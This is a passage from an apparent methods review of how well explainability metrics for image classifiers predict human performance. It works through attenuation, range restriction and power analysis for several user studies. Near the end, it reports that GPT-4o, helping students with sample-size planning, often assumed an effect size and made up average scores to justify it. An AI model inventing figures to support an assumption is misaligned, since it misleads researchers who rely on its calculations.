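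The explanation works less well for the birds, where the heatmap for the correct class fit better. That better fit may help explain why participants also did better on the birds. But Kim and colleagues had scaled the four heatmaps together to preserve differences in intensity, so participants may have judged by brightness rather than placement. On misclassified birds, judging by placement would have been misleading, because the heatmap for the classifier's wrong label hit the bird 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the true label's heatmap.

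Kim and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet task with the name of the true class on screen, and accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that the name may have led people to favour heatmaps that fit the named object, and that kind of fit is a poor guide in this task. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With Grad-CAM and a correct prediction, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2%, and the standard error of that difference is between five and six percentage points.

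Müller describes a study by Maehigashi and colleagues in which well-positioned, easily interpretable heatmaps led participants to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. If this effect is common, raising localisation scores could increase people's trust in a classifier without improving their decisions.

### What two answers per picture can show

The correlations Nguyen and colleagues reported also have a statistical problem. On average, 2.07 Grad-CAM users judged each ImageNet picture, and the numbers for the other heatmaps were similar. With two users, a picture's human accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

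Suppose all 150 pictures were equally easy, and users had an 89% chance of judging each one correctly, about the average for Grad-CAM users on these pictures. Luck alone would then give about 119 pictures a score of 100%, 29 a score of 50% and 2 a score of 0%. Accuracy would appear to differ a lot between pictures, but no metric could predict any of those differences.

Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the standard formula:

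$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Here $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each measure's variance that comes from real differences rather than chance. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) demonstrates the effect with real data from pairs of cognitive tests. Using only part of the data made each test less reliable, and the correlations between the tests shrank.

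The IoU of a given heatmap is the same every time someone computes it, so we can set its reliability to 1. For human accuracy, we have to make an assumption about how much the pictures really differ. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation $\sigma$ around a mean $p$, the reliability of one yes-or-no answer is

$$\rho_1=\frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Nguyen and colleagues graded pictures as easy, medium or hard by the classifier's confidence. Grad-CAM users judged 98% of the easy pictures correctly, 90% of the medium and 79% of the hard. These three figures have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Pictures within each group must differ too, so we assume a standard deviation of 12.5 points across all pictures. With a mean accuracy of $p=0.89$, the reliability of one answer is the variance between pictures divided by the variance of a single answer, $0.0156/0.0979\approx0.16$.

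Averaging over $k$ users raises the reliability according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which Ellis also gives:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

For two users this comes to $0.32/1.16\approx0.28$. A true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as

$$0.4\times\sqrt{1\times0.28}\approx0.21$$

That is almost exactly what Nguyen and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The result depends heavily on the assumed spread:

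| Spread of true accuracy between pictures (SD) | Reliability with two users | A true correlation of 0.4 appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 12.5 points | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 20 points | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The choice of pictures may have weakened the correlations further, because a correlation shrinks when a sample covers only part of a variable's range (*Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability*, 2022). All 150 pictures had correct labels, and even users without a heatmap were right about 86% of the correctly labelled ImageNet pictures. A better heatmap therefore had little room to improve their accuracy. The pointing game and the 0.5 cutoff also reduce each heatmap to a hit or a miss, which usually weakens correlations.

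Running the formula backwards gives only a rough estimate of the true correlation for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, $0.22/\sqrt{0.28}\approx0.42$. Ellis points out that such a correction needs an accurate reliability, though not necessarily a high one, and here the reliability is a guess. Even with a good estimate of the reliability, the corrected correlation would be very uncertain. With 150 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around 0.22 runs from about 0.06 to 0.37, which becomes 0.12 to 0.70 after correction. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (2023) reports simulations of noisy psychological tasks with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation can't be greater than 1.

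Nguyen and colleagues released their data, so someone could estimate the reliability from how often two users agreed about the same picture. A new study could also collect more answers per picture. Under the assumptions above, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 21 users per picture. If each user judged 30 of the 150 pictures, the study would need 105 users for each method, and a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.36.

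### What noise can't explain

Noise is a much weaker explanation for the other three correlations (Grad-CAM on Dogs, and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets), which were all 0.07 or lower. If the true correlation were 0.4 and the reliability 0.28, a single comparison would give a correlation that low only about 4% of the time. Even with a reliability of 0.12, the chance of all three being that low would be below 1%, if we treat the comparisons as independent. A moderate relationship between localisation and accuracy could exist for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but it's unlikely to hold for all of these methods and datasets.

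The *HIVE* results are a little less vulnerable to noise because five participants saw each picture. If one confidence rating was as reliable as one yes-or-no answer in the example above, the average of five would have a reliability of about 0.49, and a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.28. Kim and colleagues report a correlation near zero, but it is with how confident people were, not with how often they were right.

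Users often judged labels correctly even though the heatmap was in the wrong place, and this finding doesn't depend on the correlations. Two answers are too few to show much about a single picture, but noise can't make a whole group of users look accurate if they were mostly guessing.

The salient-object map also did about as well as Grad-CAM on both datasets. Each group's average comes from at least 900 answers, so the noise in individual pictures largely cancels out. Separate calculations are needed to determine how many participants it would take to detect a difference between the two methods, and whether such close results show that they are equivalent.

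Although the averages on ImageNet were similar, the gap between the two displays depended on whether the label was correct. When it was, Grad-CAM users were right 89% of the time and salient-object users 84% of the time. Across all the mislabelled pictures, including the adversarial ones, salient-object users must have been ahead by roughly two points for the totals to be so close. Grad-CAM may have made people slightly more trusting, as Extremal Perturbation and nearest neighbours did on Dogs. With a different mix of right and wrong labels, the same users could have put either display clearly ahead.

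Müller's review contains similar results from studies that deliberately made heatmaps worse. For example, Chu and colleagues asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces, and people were as accurate with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones. Müller suspects that heatmap quality has a weak effect that is hard to detect among larger influences, such as how ambiguous the pictures are. But this applies mainly to tasks in which people judge the picture. When people had to predict the classifier's output, they did worse with heatmaps made without the classifier than with no explanation.

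## Do faithfulness scores predict how well people understand a model?

In the largest study of this question, Colin and colleagues found that people who had learned from more faithful heatmaps were no better at predicting a classifier's output, and perhaps slightly worse. This is more surprising than the weak results for localisation, because people who want to understand a classifier need to know what it relies on. But the study compared only six attribution methods, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship, and their heatmaps also looked very different.

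### Six methods on three tasks

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz and attention checks. Each person did one of three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier decided by the background, snow or grass.
- **Leaves.** The classifier told two plant families apart by fine details such as the veins or the leaf margin. The overall shape of the leaf was no help.
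- **Kit fox or red fox.** This was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused the two.

In the two animal tasks, the classifier got half of the pictures wrong, so someone who named the animal correctly would have predicted its output only 50% of the time.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different method: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, Saliency, SmoothGrad or Occlusion. Saliency scores a pixel by how much a tiny change to it would affect the classifier's output. SmoothGrad averages Saliency maps over noisy copies of the picture. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the classifier's score. A baseline group saw no explanation, and a control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, which contained no information about the classifier.

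Each participant went through three sessions, with five training pictures and then seven test pictures without heatmaps. They could look back at the training pictures during the test, so it didn't depend much on memory. The overall Utility score is a group's average accuracy over all three sessions divided by the baseline group's, so 1.20 means 20% more correct predictions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
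|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The baseline group's average accuracy was about 62% for huskies and wolves, 75% for leaves and 60% for foxes. Heatmaps clearly helped with the first two tasks. For foxes, no method beat the baseline, and the differences between the eight groups were not significant.

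The paper seems to understate how much the explanations mattered. Eta squared is the share of the variance in a measure that group membership accounts for. Colin and colleagues report 0.089 for the husky task, with a test statistic of F(7, 234) = 9.19. If each participant contributes one average accuracy, these numbers should give

$$\eta^2=\frac{7\times9.19}{7\times9.19+234}\approx0.22$$

For the leaves, the same calculation gives 0.11, but the paper reports 0.042. The published values may also include the variation between each person's three sessions in the total. That would shrink both values, and both are about 40% of what the formula gives. The type of explanation, then, accounts for roughly a fifth of the differences in people's average accuracy on the husky task.

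### The comparison with faithfulness

Colin and colleagues compared each method's deletion score with its Utility on every task to find out why heatmaps helped with some tasks and not others. They found no sign that low faithfulness explained the failure on the foxes. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. They describe the overall relationship as weak and possibly negative, and warn that focusing too much on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. Insertion and a third faithfulness metric, μFidelity, predicted Utility no better.

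A different choice of replacement pixels might have changed the result, but even a perfect metric would have had trouble with so few methods.

### What six methods can show

A correlation across $n$ methods is significant at the 5% level only if it is larger than

$$r_{\text{crit}}=\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+n-2}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of the t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For six methods, $t$ is 2.776 and the threshold is 0.81.

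| Number of methods | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

With six methods, a measured correlation of zero between faithfulness and Utility has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.81 to 0.81. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, which would make faithfulness a useful guide, six randomly chosen methods would show a negative correlation about one time in eight.

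Pooling the three tasks gives 18 points, but these are the same six methods measured three times, not 18 independent methods. Each task also has its own classifier and pictures, so a difference between tasks can look like a relationship between methods, or hide one.

Two of the three tasks also offered little for a metric to predict. The F-value for the leaves implies that accuracy within a group had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With 30 people per group, chance alone would give the group averages a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the averages of the six heatmap groups actually varied by 1.9. On the foxes, chance would give 2.0 points and the actual figure was 2.3. Most of the apparent ranking on these tasks could therefore be noise, which pulls correlations towards zero, as it did for the localisation scores. The methods clearly differed only on the husky task, where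 the standard deviation was 6.4 points and chance would give about 2.6. The main evidence is therefore six data points from that task.

A narrow range of faithfulness scores would weaken the correlation further. Suppose faithfulness and human accuracy correlate at $r$ across all possible explanations, from random heatmaps to the best available. If the methods in a study cover only a fraction $u$ of that spread in faithfulness, measured by the standard deviation, the expected correlation falls to

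$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If faithfulness scores and people's understanding had a correlation of 0.6 across the full range of methods, the correlation would be 0.35 among methods that cover half the spread of scores and 0.18 among methods that cover a quarter of it. Studies probably cover only part of the range, because researchers rarely test methods they expect to be bad.

On both tasks where heatmaps helped, people who saw a control map, which contained no information about the classifier, were less accurate than people who saw a heatmap from any of the six attribution methods. This is some evidence that large differences in faithfulness matter. It would have been useful to include the control maps in the comparison with deletion scores, to cover a wider range of faithfulness.

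### Three methods and seven metrics

Kares and colleagues used more metrics but fewer methods. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology and assigned each to Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps mostly show the edges of objects. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw three pictures from one ImageNet class with their heatmaps, estimated what percentage of the class the classifier would label correctly, and predicted which of six further pictures it would get right.

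| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the accuracy estimate (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. They also predicted single pictures significantly better than LIME users, but not significantly better than Guided Backpropagation users. On the five-point rating scales, Grad-CAM differed from the other methods by at most 0.18, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The performance advantages were also small, since an estimate off by 18 points is only slightly more useful than one off by 21.

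Kares and colleagues conclude that the metrics did not match the user results, because Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven metrics. But Grad-CAM, which came first with users, had the best insertion score. Subtracting deletion from insertion, as many benchmarks do, gives 0.782 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.774 for Grad-CAM and 0.747 for LIME. The top two are practically tied, and LIME is last, as it was with users. With only three methods, two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

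They also checked whether people's estimates were better for classes whose heatmaps had better scores. Of 21 associations, 12 were significant, but in seven of those, better scores were associated with worse estimates. For example, among LIME users, a 0.1 increase in insertion score was associated with an error about one point larger. Among Guided Backpropagation users, a 0.05 decrease in deletion score was associated with an error about two points smaller, as expected. The localisation metric, which measures how much of the heatmap's total value lies inside the marked box, did comparatively well. A 0.1 increase was associated with an error 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation.

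Two of the seven unexpected results may come from a misread scale. Kares and colleagues interpret a low value on their sparseness metric as meaning that a heatmap is concise. But this metric ranks the three methods in the reverse order of their other complexity measure, and Guided Backpropagation, whose maps consist mostly of thin edges, has the highest value. A high value therefore probably means a concise heatmap. If so, the associations between sparseness and accuracy for Guided Backpropagation and LIME were in the expected direction.

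The other associations are doubtful for a different reason. The metrics varied only between the twelve classes, and everyone in a group saw the same heatmaps. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treated each of the hundreds of answers as new evidence about the metric, which makes chance patterns look significant.

The classes also differed in ways unrelated to the heatmaps. If everyone guessed that the classifier is right 75% of the time, the error would be 5 points for a class with a true accuracy of 80% and 35 points for one with 40%. Any metric that differs between these two classes would then seem to predict how well people understand the classifier. Deletion and insertion probably differ between them, because both depend on the classifier's confidence in the original picture.

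### Heatmaps that look different

Attribution methods differ in how their explanations look as well as in faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces a few smooth blobs because it stretches a coarse grid of values over the picture, while saliency produces scattered dots. If the more faithful methods also tend to produce explanations that are harder to read, a comparison between methods can hide the benefit of faithfulness.

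Suppose each additional 0.1 of faithfulness raises people's accuracy by two points, and each additional 0.1 of visual clutter lowers it by the same amount. If method A is 0.1 more faithful than method B but 0.2 more cluttered, A's users will be two points less accurate than B's. Across many such methods, faithfulness could correlate negatively with accuracy even though it always raises accuracy when clutter is held constant.

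Colin and colleagues found that simpler heatmaps were strongly associated with higher Utility on one of the two tasks where heatmaps helped, but they found no clear pattern on the other. They measured a heatmap's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file.

The best level of detail also seems to depend on the task. Saliency was joint worst of the six methods on huskies and wolves but joint best on leaves, while Grad-CAM's score fell from 1.34 to 1.10. Colin and colleagues suggest that Saliency breaks up a large area, such as a snowy background, into dots, so people don't recognise it as one thing. On the leaves, where the classifier used fine details, Grad-CAM and Occlusion were too coarse to show them clearly. This is plausible, but the differences between methods on the leaves were small enough to be mostly chance.

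The study by Kares and colleagues has a more obvious confound. Grad-CAM users saw the heatmap on top of the photograph, while the LIME maps showed the photograph only faintly and the Guided Backpropagation maps didn't show it at all. All groups also saw the original photograph above the map, but Grad-CAM users didn't have to match the two in their heads. This could explain some or all of Grad-CAM's two- or three-point advantage.

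Guided Backpropagation did better in an experiment where edges were useful for the task. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, showed 62 people partly hidden photographs of angry and happy faces. They revealed the pixels in order of importance according to one of three methods, from 5% of the picture up to 60%, and asked at each step which emotion the face showed. People recognised the emotion most accurately with Guided Backpropagation and least accurately with the plain gradient, and the gap was largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. When the classifier labelled the same partly hidden faces, the three methods had no clear ranking.

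This is weak evidence against faithfulness metrics. The participants were recognising a face, not predicting the classifier's output, and a method that traces the outline of the mouth will help them recognise it whatever the classifier relies on. The classifier also labelled only about 59% of the full photographs correctly, while always answering "happy" would have scored 61%, so we can't expect its accuracy on partly hidden faces to show much about which pixels matter.

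### Where the classifier looks, and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues also suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image affect a classifier's decision, but not which features of those parts matter. A heatmap might highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their length, shape or colour was decisive. This hardly matters for huskies and wolves, because anyone who sees the background highlighted can tell snow from grass. But kit foxes and red foxes have similar-looking ears in the same place. If Colin and colleagues are right, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would not have helped people with the foxes.

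To test this, they cut out the regions each method highlighted and measured how similar the regions from the two classes looked, using a neural network that approximates human judgements of similarity. Similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. They report that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions looked more alike. Their published figures give a correlation between similarity and Utility of −0.97 on huskies and wolves, about −0.6 on leaves and −0.3 on foxes.

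Only the first of these passes the threshold for six methods, and it may partly reflect faithfulness. A correct heatmap highlights snow in one class and grass in the other, which look different, while a heatmap that wrongly highlights the animals shows two similar patches of fur. Low similarity on this task could therefore indicate a kind of correctness that the deletion score did not capture.

On the leaves, Integrated Gradients significantly improved people's predictions even though its similarity was 0.411, slightly higher than that of any method on the foxes. This result also contradicts the idea that heatmaps stop being useful above a certain level of similarity.

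If people need to know what the classifier detects, showing them should help most on the foxes. *CRAFT* (2022) tested this with the same three tasks. Its method, also called CRAFT, finds visual concepts that the classifier uses, illustrates each with typical cut-outs from other pictures, and shows where they occur in the current one. Its Utility was 1.53 on huskies and wolves, well above Grad-CAM's 1.34, and 1.15 on leaves, about the same as the best heatmaps. On the foxes it was only 0.87, and a version that showed the concepts without their location scored 0.88. The extra information helped most on huskies and wolves, where heatmaps already worked, and did not help on the foxes, where they had failed. The cut-outs may still have been too vague, or the classifier's mistakes about foxes may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

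*VisionLogic* (2025) tested CRAFT again, along with a new method of its own, on 465 participants and got very different results. On huskies and wolves, CRAFT's Utility was 0.89, down from 1.53 in the earlier study. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 1.03, so sampling error among these participants can't explain the fall. Several things had changed, including the number of training pictures and the display, which now marked the concepts with plain boxes. The fox task was also much easier, with baseline accuracy up from 60% to 86%, and again no method beat the baseline.

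CRAFT's score changed by 0.64, more than twice the difference between the best and worst heatmaps in the original study (0.28). The new display may not account for all of that change, but a Utility score clearly depends on the whole experimental set-up, not just the explanation method. Comparing it with a faithfulness score, which ignores the set-up, can easily be misleading.

### Metrics for counterfactual explanations

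Metrics are also weakly related to people's ratings of explanations other than heatmaps, although these ratings don't measure performance. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the output, for example that a model would have called a mushroom edible if it had smelled different. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 such explanations on qualities such as understandability, plausibility and satisfaction. The explanations came from models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease.

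They compared the average ratings with seven metrics, such as how many features the explanation changes and how close the changed case is to real data. Across all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. That metric measures whether the changed case lies closer to its new class than to any other. The other six had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

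These averages combine stronger correlations that differ in direction between datasets. Several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms (−0.38 to −0.64), and several correlated positively for obesity (0.37 to 0.52). One metric, the diversity of the changed features, correlated negatively for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. This inference depends on how they coded the answers, because the rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no") and they don't mention reversing it. With either coding, the direction differs between the datasets, so a single correlation across different tasks can be close to zero even if the metric matters in each of them.

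With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.5 or higher. The researchers reasonably argue that a metric needs a strong correlation to replace user studies, but a metric with a correlation of 0.3 could still help developers discard bad explanations before testing the rest on people.

### A method that scores no better than chance

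Metrics and performance agreed better in a study that included a clearly poor method. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) compared SHAP, LIME and Anchor, a method that gives if-then rules, in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. To test faithfulness, they mixed sentences written by people and by ChatGPT, and checked whether the words an explanation marked as important came from sentences that matched the detector's verdict, human or machine. They then asked 36 computer science students to predict the detectors' verdicts on a set of documents before and after seeing explanations for other documents.

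| Method | Faithfulness test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.69 | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| Anchor | 0.59 | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| LIME | 0.55 | 74.1% | 64.4% |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | – |

The methods ranked in the same order for faithfulness and for their effect on the students' predictions. Students' improvement with SHAP was not significant. LIME did no better than random scores on the faithfulness test and made students significantly worse at predicting the detectors' outputs, but they rated it the most useful of the three.

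Here too, three methods are too few to establish a relationship, and the explanations differed in appearance. LIME showed only the ten most influential words, whereas SHAP scored every word in the document. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest this difference may explain part of the result. To separate the effects of correctness and appearance, researchers have to vary how correct an explanation is while keeping its format the same, as Baer and colleagues did.

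## How small a difference in human performance can a user study detect?

With about 30 people per method and 30 questions per person, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a user study can reliably detect an accuracy difference of about five percentage points. The real differences between explanation methods are probably smaller than that in most decision tasks, and detecting them would often take hundreds or thousands of people per method.

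### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose two groups of $n$ people each use a different explanation method, and individual scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both groups. If researchers repeated the study many times, the difference between the two group averages would vary with a standard error of

$$SE=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would pass the cutoff only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true difference $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

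$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}=2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ and writing $d$ for $\delta/\sigma$ gives

$$n=\frac{2\times2.80^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

| Cohen's d | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

Because $d$ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The exact calculation for a t-test adds one or two people per group.

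The next table applies the formula to four of the comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues. The last column uses the actual group sizes, which were between 30 and 34.

| Comparison | Observed difference (points) | d | People per group needed | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and confidence only, ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.02 | 54,000 | 5.9 |
| Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, ImageNet | 1.27 | 0.17 | 550 | 5.3 |
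| Grad-CAM and nearest neighbours, ImageNet | 3.50 | 0.49 | 64 | 5.0 |
| Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, Dogs | 3.89 | 0.39 | 103 | 7.1 |

The required sample sizes, unlike the minimum detectable effects, assume that the true differences equal the observed ones, which is very uncertain with groups this small. If Extremal Perturbation really made people 1.27 points more accurate than Grad-CAM on ImageNet, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 10% of the time. It would miss even a true advantage of five points about a quarter of the time.

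### More people or more questions?

Scores differ between people for two reasons. Some people are better at the task, and everyone's score also depends on luck, because 30 questions are a small sample of all the questions they could have been asked. If someone has a probability $p$ of answering each of $k$ questions correctly, luck alone gives their score a variance of $p(1-p)/k$. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the total variance is approximately

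$$\sigma^2\approx\tau^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

In the ImageNet experiment, average accuracy with Grad-CAM was about 72.5% and each user answered 30 scored questions. Trial noise, the part due to luck, therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.725\times0.275}{30}}\approx0.0815$$

or 8.15 points. The observed standard deviation for Grad-CAM users was 8.11 points, and the average across the five groups was about 7.4. Trial noise is enough to explain all of this spread, and chance can explain why some groups varied even less. The users' true accuracies must have been similar, perhaps partly because of the strict attention checks.

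On Dogs, people did differ in true accuracy. The average standard deviation was about 10.6 points, while trial noise alone would produce about 8.9. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.6 points between people. This makes sense, since some people know more about dog breeds than others, and the attention checks on this dataset were less strict.

Asking each person twice as many questions helps as much as recruiting twice as many people if people hardly differ in accuracy, but it helps less if they differ a lot. The following table shows how many people per group a study needs to detect a three-point difference at an average accuracy of 72.5%.

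| Spread of true accuracy between people (SD) | 30 questions each | 60 questions each | 120 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 116 | 58 | 29 |
| 6 points | 179 | 121 | 92 |
| 10 points | 290 | 232 | 203 |

If people did not differ, only the total number of answers would matter, and each group would need about 3,500. With a spread of 10 points between people, each group needs at least about 174 people, however many questions each person answers.

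More questions also make a study longer. Nguyen and colleagues told users to expect the session to take about 50 minutes, so doubling the number of questions could easily have made people tired or careless. Splitting a longer test over two sessions would reduce this problem, but some participants would not return.

Guessing also makes effects harder to detect. Suppose people know the answer to some yes-or-no questions and guess at random on the rest. If a better explanation raises the share of questions they can answer from 45% to 49%, their accuracy rises only from 72.5% to 74.5%, because they would have guessed half of the additional answers correctly anyway. The effect on accuracy is half the effect on knowledge, so the study needs about four times as many people as one that measured knowledge directly, assuming scores vary equally in both.

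Trial noise also makes Cohen's d depend on the length of the test. If people don't differ in true accuracy, an advantage of 1.3 percentage points gives a d of 0.16 with 30 questions and 0.32 with 120. The longer test gives a larger d because individual scores are less noisy, not because the explanation is more useful. Standardised effects are therefore hard to compare between studies with different numbers of questions, and percentage points are usually easier to interpret.

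### The limits of a 21-question test

Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per group and 21 test questions per person. Even if everyone in a group had the same true accuracy, chance variation in their answers would limit how small a difference such a study could detect. The table gives this limit for a comparison between two heatmap methods, using the average accuracy of the six heatmap groups on each task. Utility is accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation.

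| Task | Trial noise (SD, points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Same effect in Utility | Gap between best and worst heatmap method in Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 9.7 | 7.0 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Leaves | 8.2 | 6.0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 10.8 | 7.8 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Under these ideal conditions, even the gap between the best and worst methods was only just large enough to detect on the leaves, and it was too small to detect on the foxes.

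The real limits were higher because people also differed in ability. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation within groups of about 10 points on the leaves and 14.5 on the huskies and wolves. This raises the minimum detectable difference in Utility to about 0.10 for the leaves and 0.17 for the huskies and wolves. On the husky task, Grad-CAM scored 1.34 and Saliency 1.06, a difference well above the limit. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Occlusion scored 1.15, 1.20 and 1.22, and their order could easily be due to chance.

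### Planning the sample size

Researchers can do these calculations before they recruit anyone. Baer and colleagues aimed for 50 people per condition, which gave them 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 points with a one-sided test. A one-sided test looks for a difference in only one direction, so the formula uses 1.64 instead of 1.96. Their figures imply that they expected individual scores to have a standard deviation of about 17 points. With a two-sided test, the same number of people would have given them 80% power to detect a difference of about 9.7 points.

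Kares and colleagues compared three methods and wanted 80% power to detect an effect of f = 0.175. Cohen's f is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. They describe the calculation as a one-way analysis of variance, the standard test for comparing several averages, and report that it required 174 people. But the standard calculation for that test gives about 317, and 174 people would give just over 50% power.

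They probably used a different option in G*Power, a widely used program for such calculations. Each participant judged 12 image classes, and an average of 12 judgements is less noisy than a single one. If a person's judgements correlate at 0.5, which is G*Power's default, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1+11\times0.5}{12}\approx0.54$$

times that of a single judgement. Multiplying 317 by 0.54 gives about 172, or 174 after rounding up to three equal groups. If this is what they did, the plan was reasonable for the 12 judgements, provided that the correlation was realistic and that 0.175 referred to single judgements. It would not cover the ratings of trust and satisfaction, which participants gave only once, at the end.

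Published confidence intervals let us check the minimum detectable effect without guessing how the researchers planned the study. Half the width of a 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors and the minimum detectable effect is 2.80, so the minimum detectable effect is about 1.43 times the half-width. For the errors in people's accuracy estimates, the interval for the difference between Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM ran from 0.16 to 4.24 points. Half its width is 2.04, so the study had 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.9 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 2.2 points.

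The same method gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.3 points for satisfaction and 0.5 points for trust, on scales from 1 to 5. The study would therefore probably have missed a true difference of a third of a point in trust.

Mistakes with G*Power seem to be common. Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026, *PowerMeter*) gave 60 computer science students a study description and asked them to calculate the sample size. The description specified the type of test, its direction, the significance level and the power. Of the 29 students who used G*Power, only 14 entered all four correctly. With PowerMeter, a tool Martius and colleagues designed to guide users through the steps, 44 out of 60 did. The students had little practical experience, so established researchers might do better.

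Another 31 students used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, an older model, and 30 of them got the right settings. But the model often assumed an effect of d = 0.5 and then made up average scores to justify it. The assumed effect greatly changes how many people a study needs. Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes 63 people per group, whereas detecting the observed difference between Extremal Perturbation and Grad-CAM on ImageNet would take 550.

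Most researchers in explainable AI don't report a power analysis. Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and July 2022, and 194 of them gave no reason for their sample size, either statistical or practical, such as a limited budget. Of the 126 papers that used only quantitative methods, 111 reported no power analysis. Some researchers may have done one without mentioning it, but Peters and Carman reasonably doubt that many would leave out something that makes their study look stronger.

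Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples, although the correlation was weak (0.18). Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the 220 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 127 of those gave no justification for their sample size. A larger sample would not always make such conclusions safer. Recruiting 500 people from the same website instead of 50 reduces random error, but it doesn't show whether doctors would respond the same way.

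Power analyses are also rare in the wider field of human–computer interaction. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier count in which only five of 519 experimental papers from CHI, a leading conference in the field, used a power analysis.

### Comparing many methods at once

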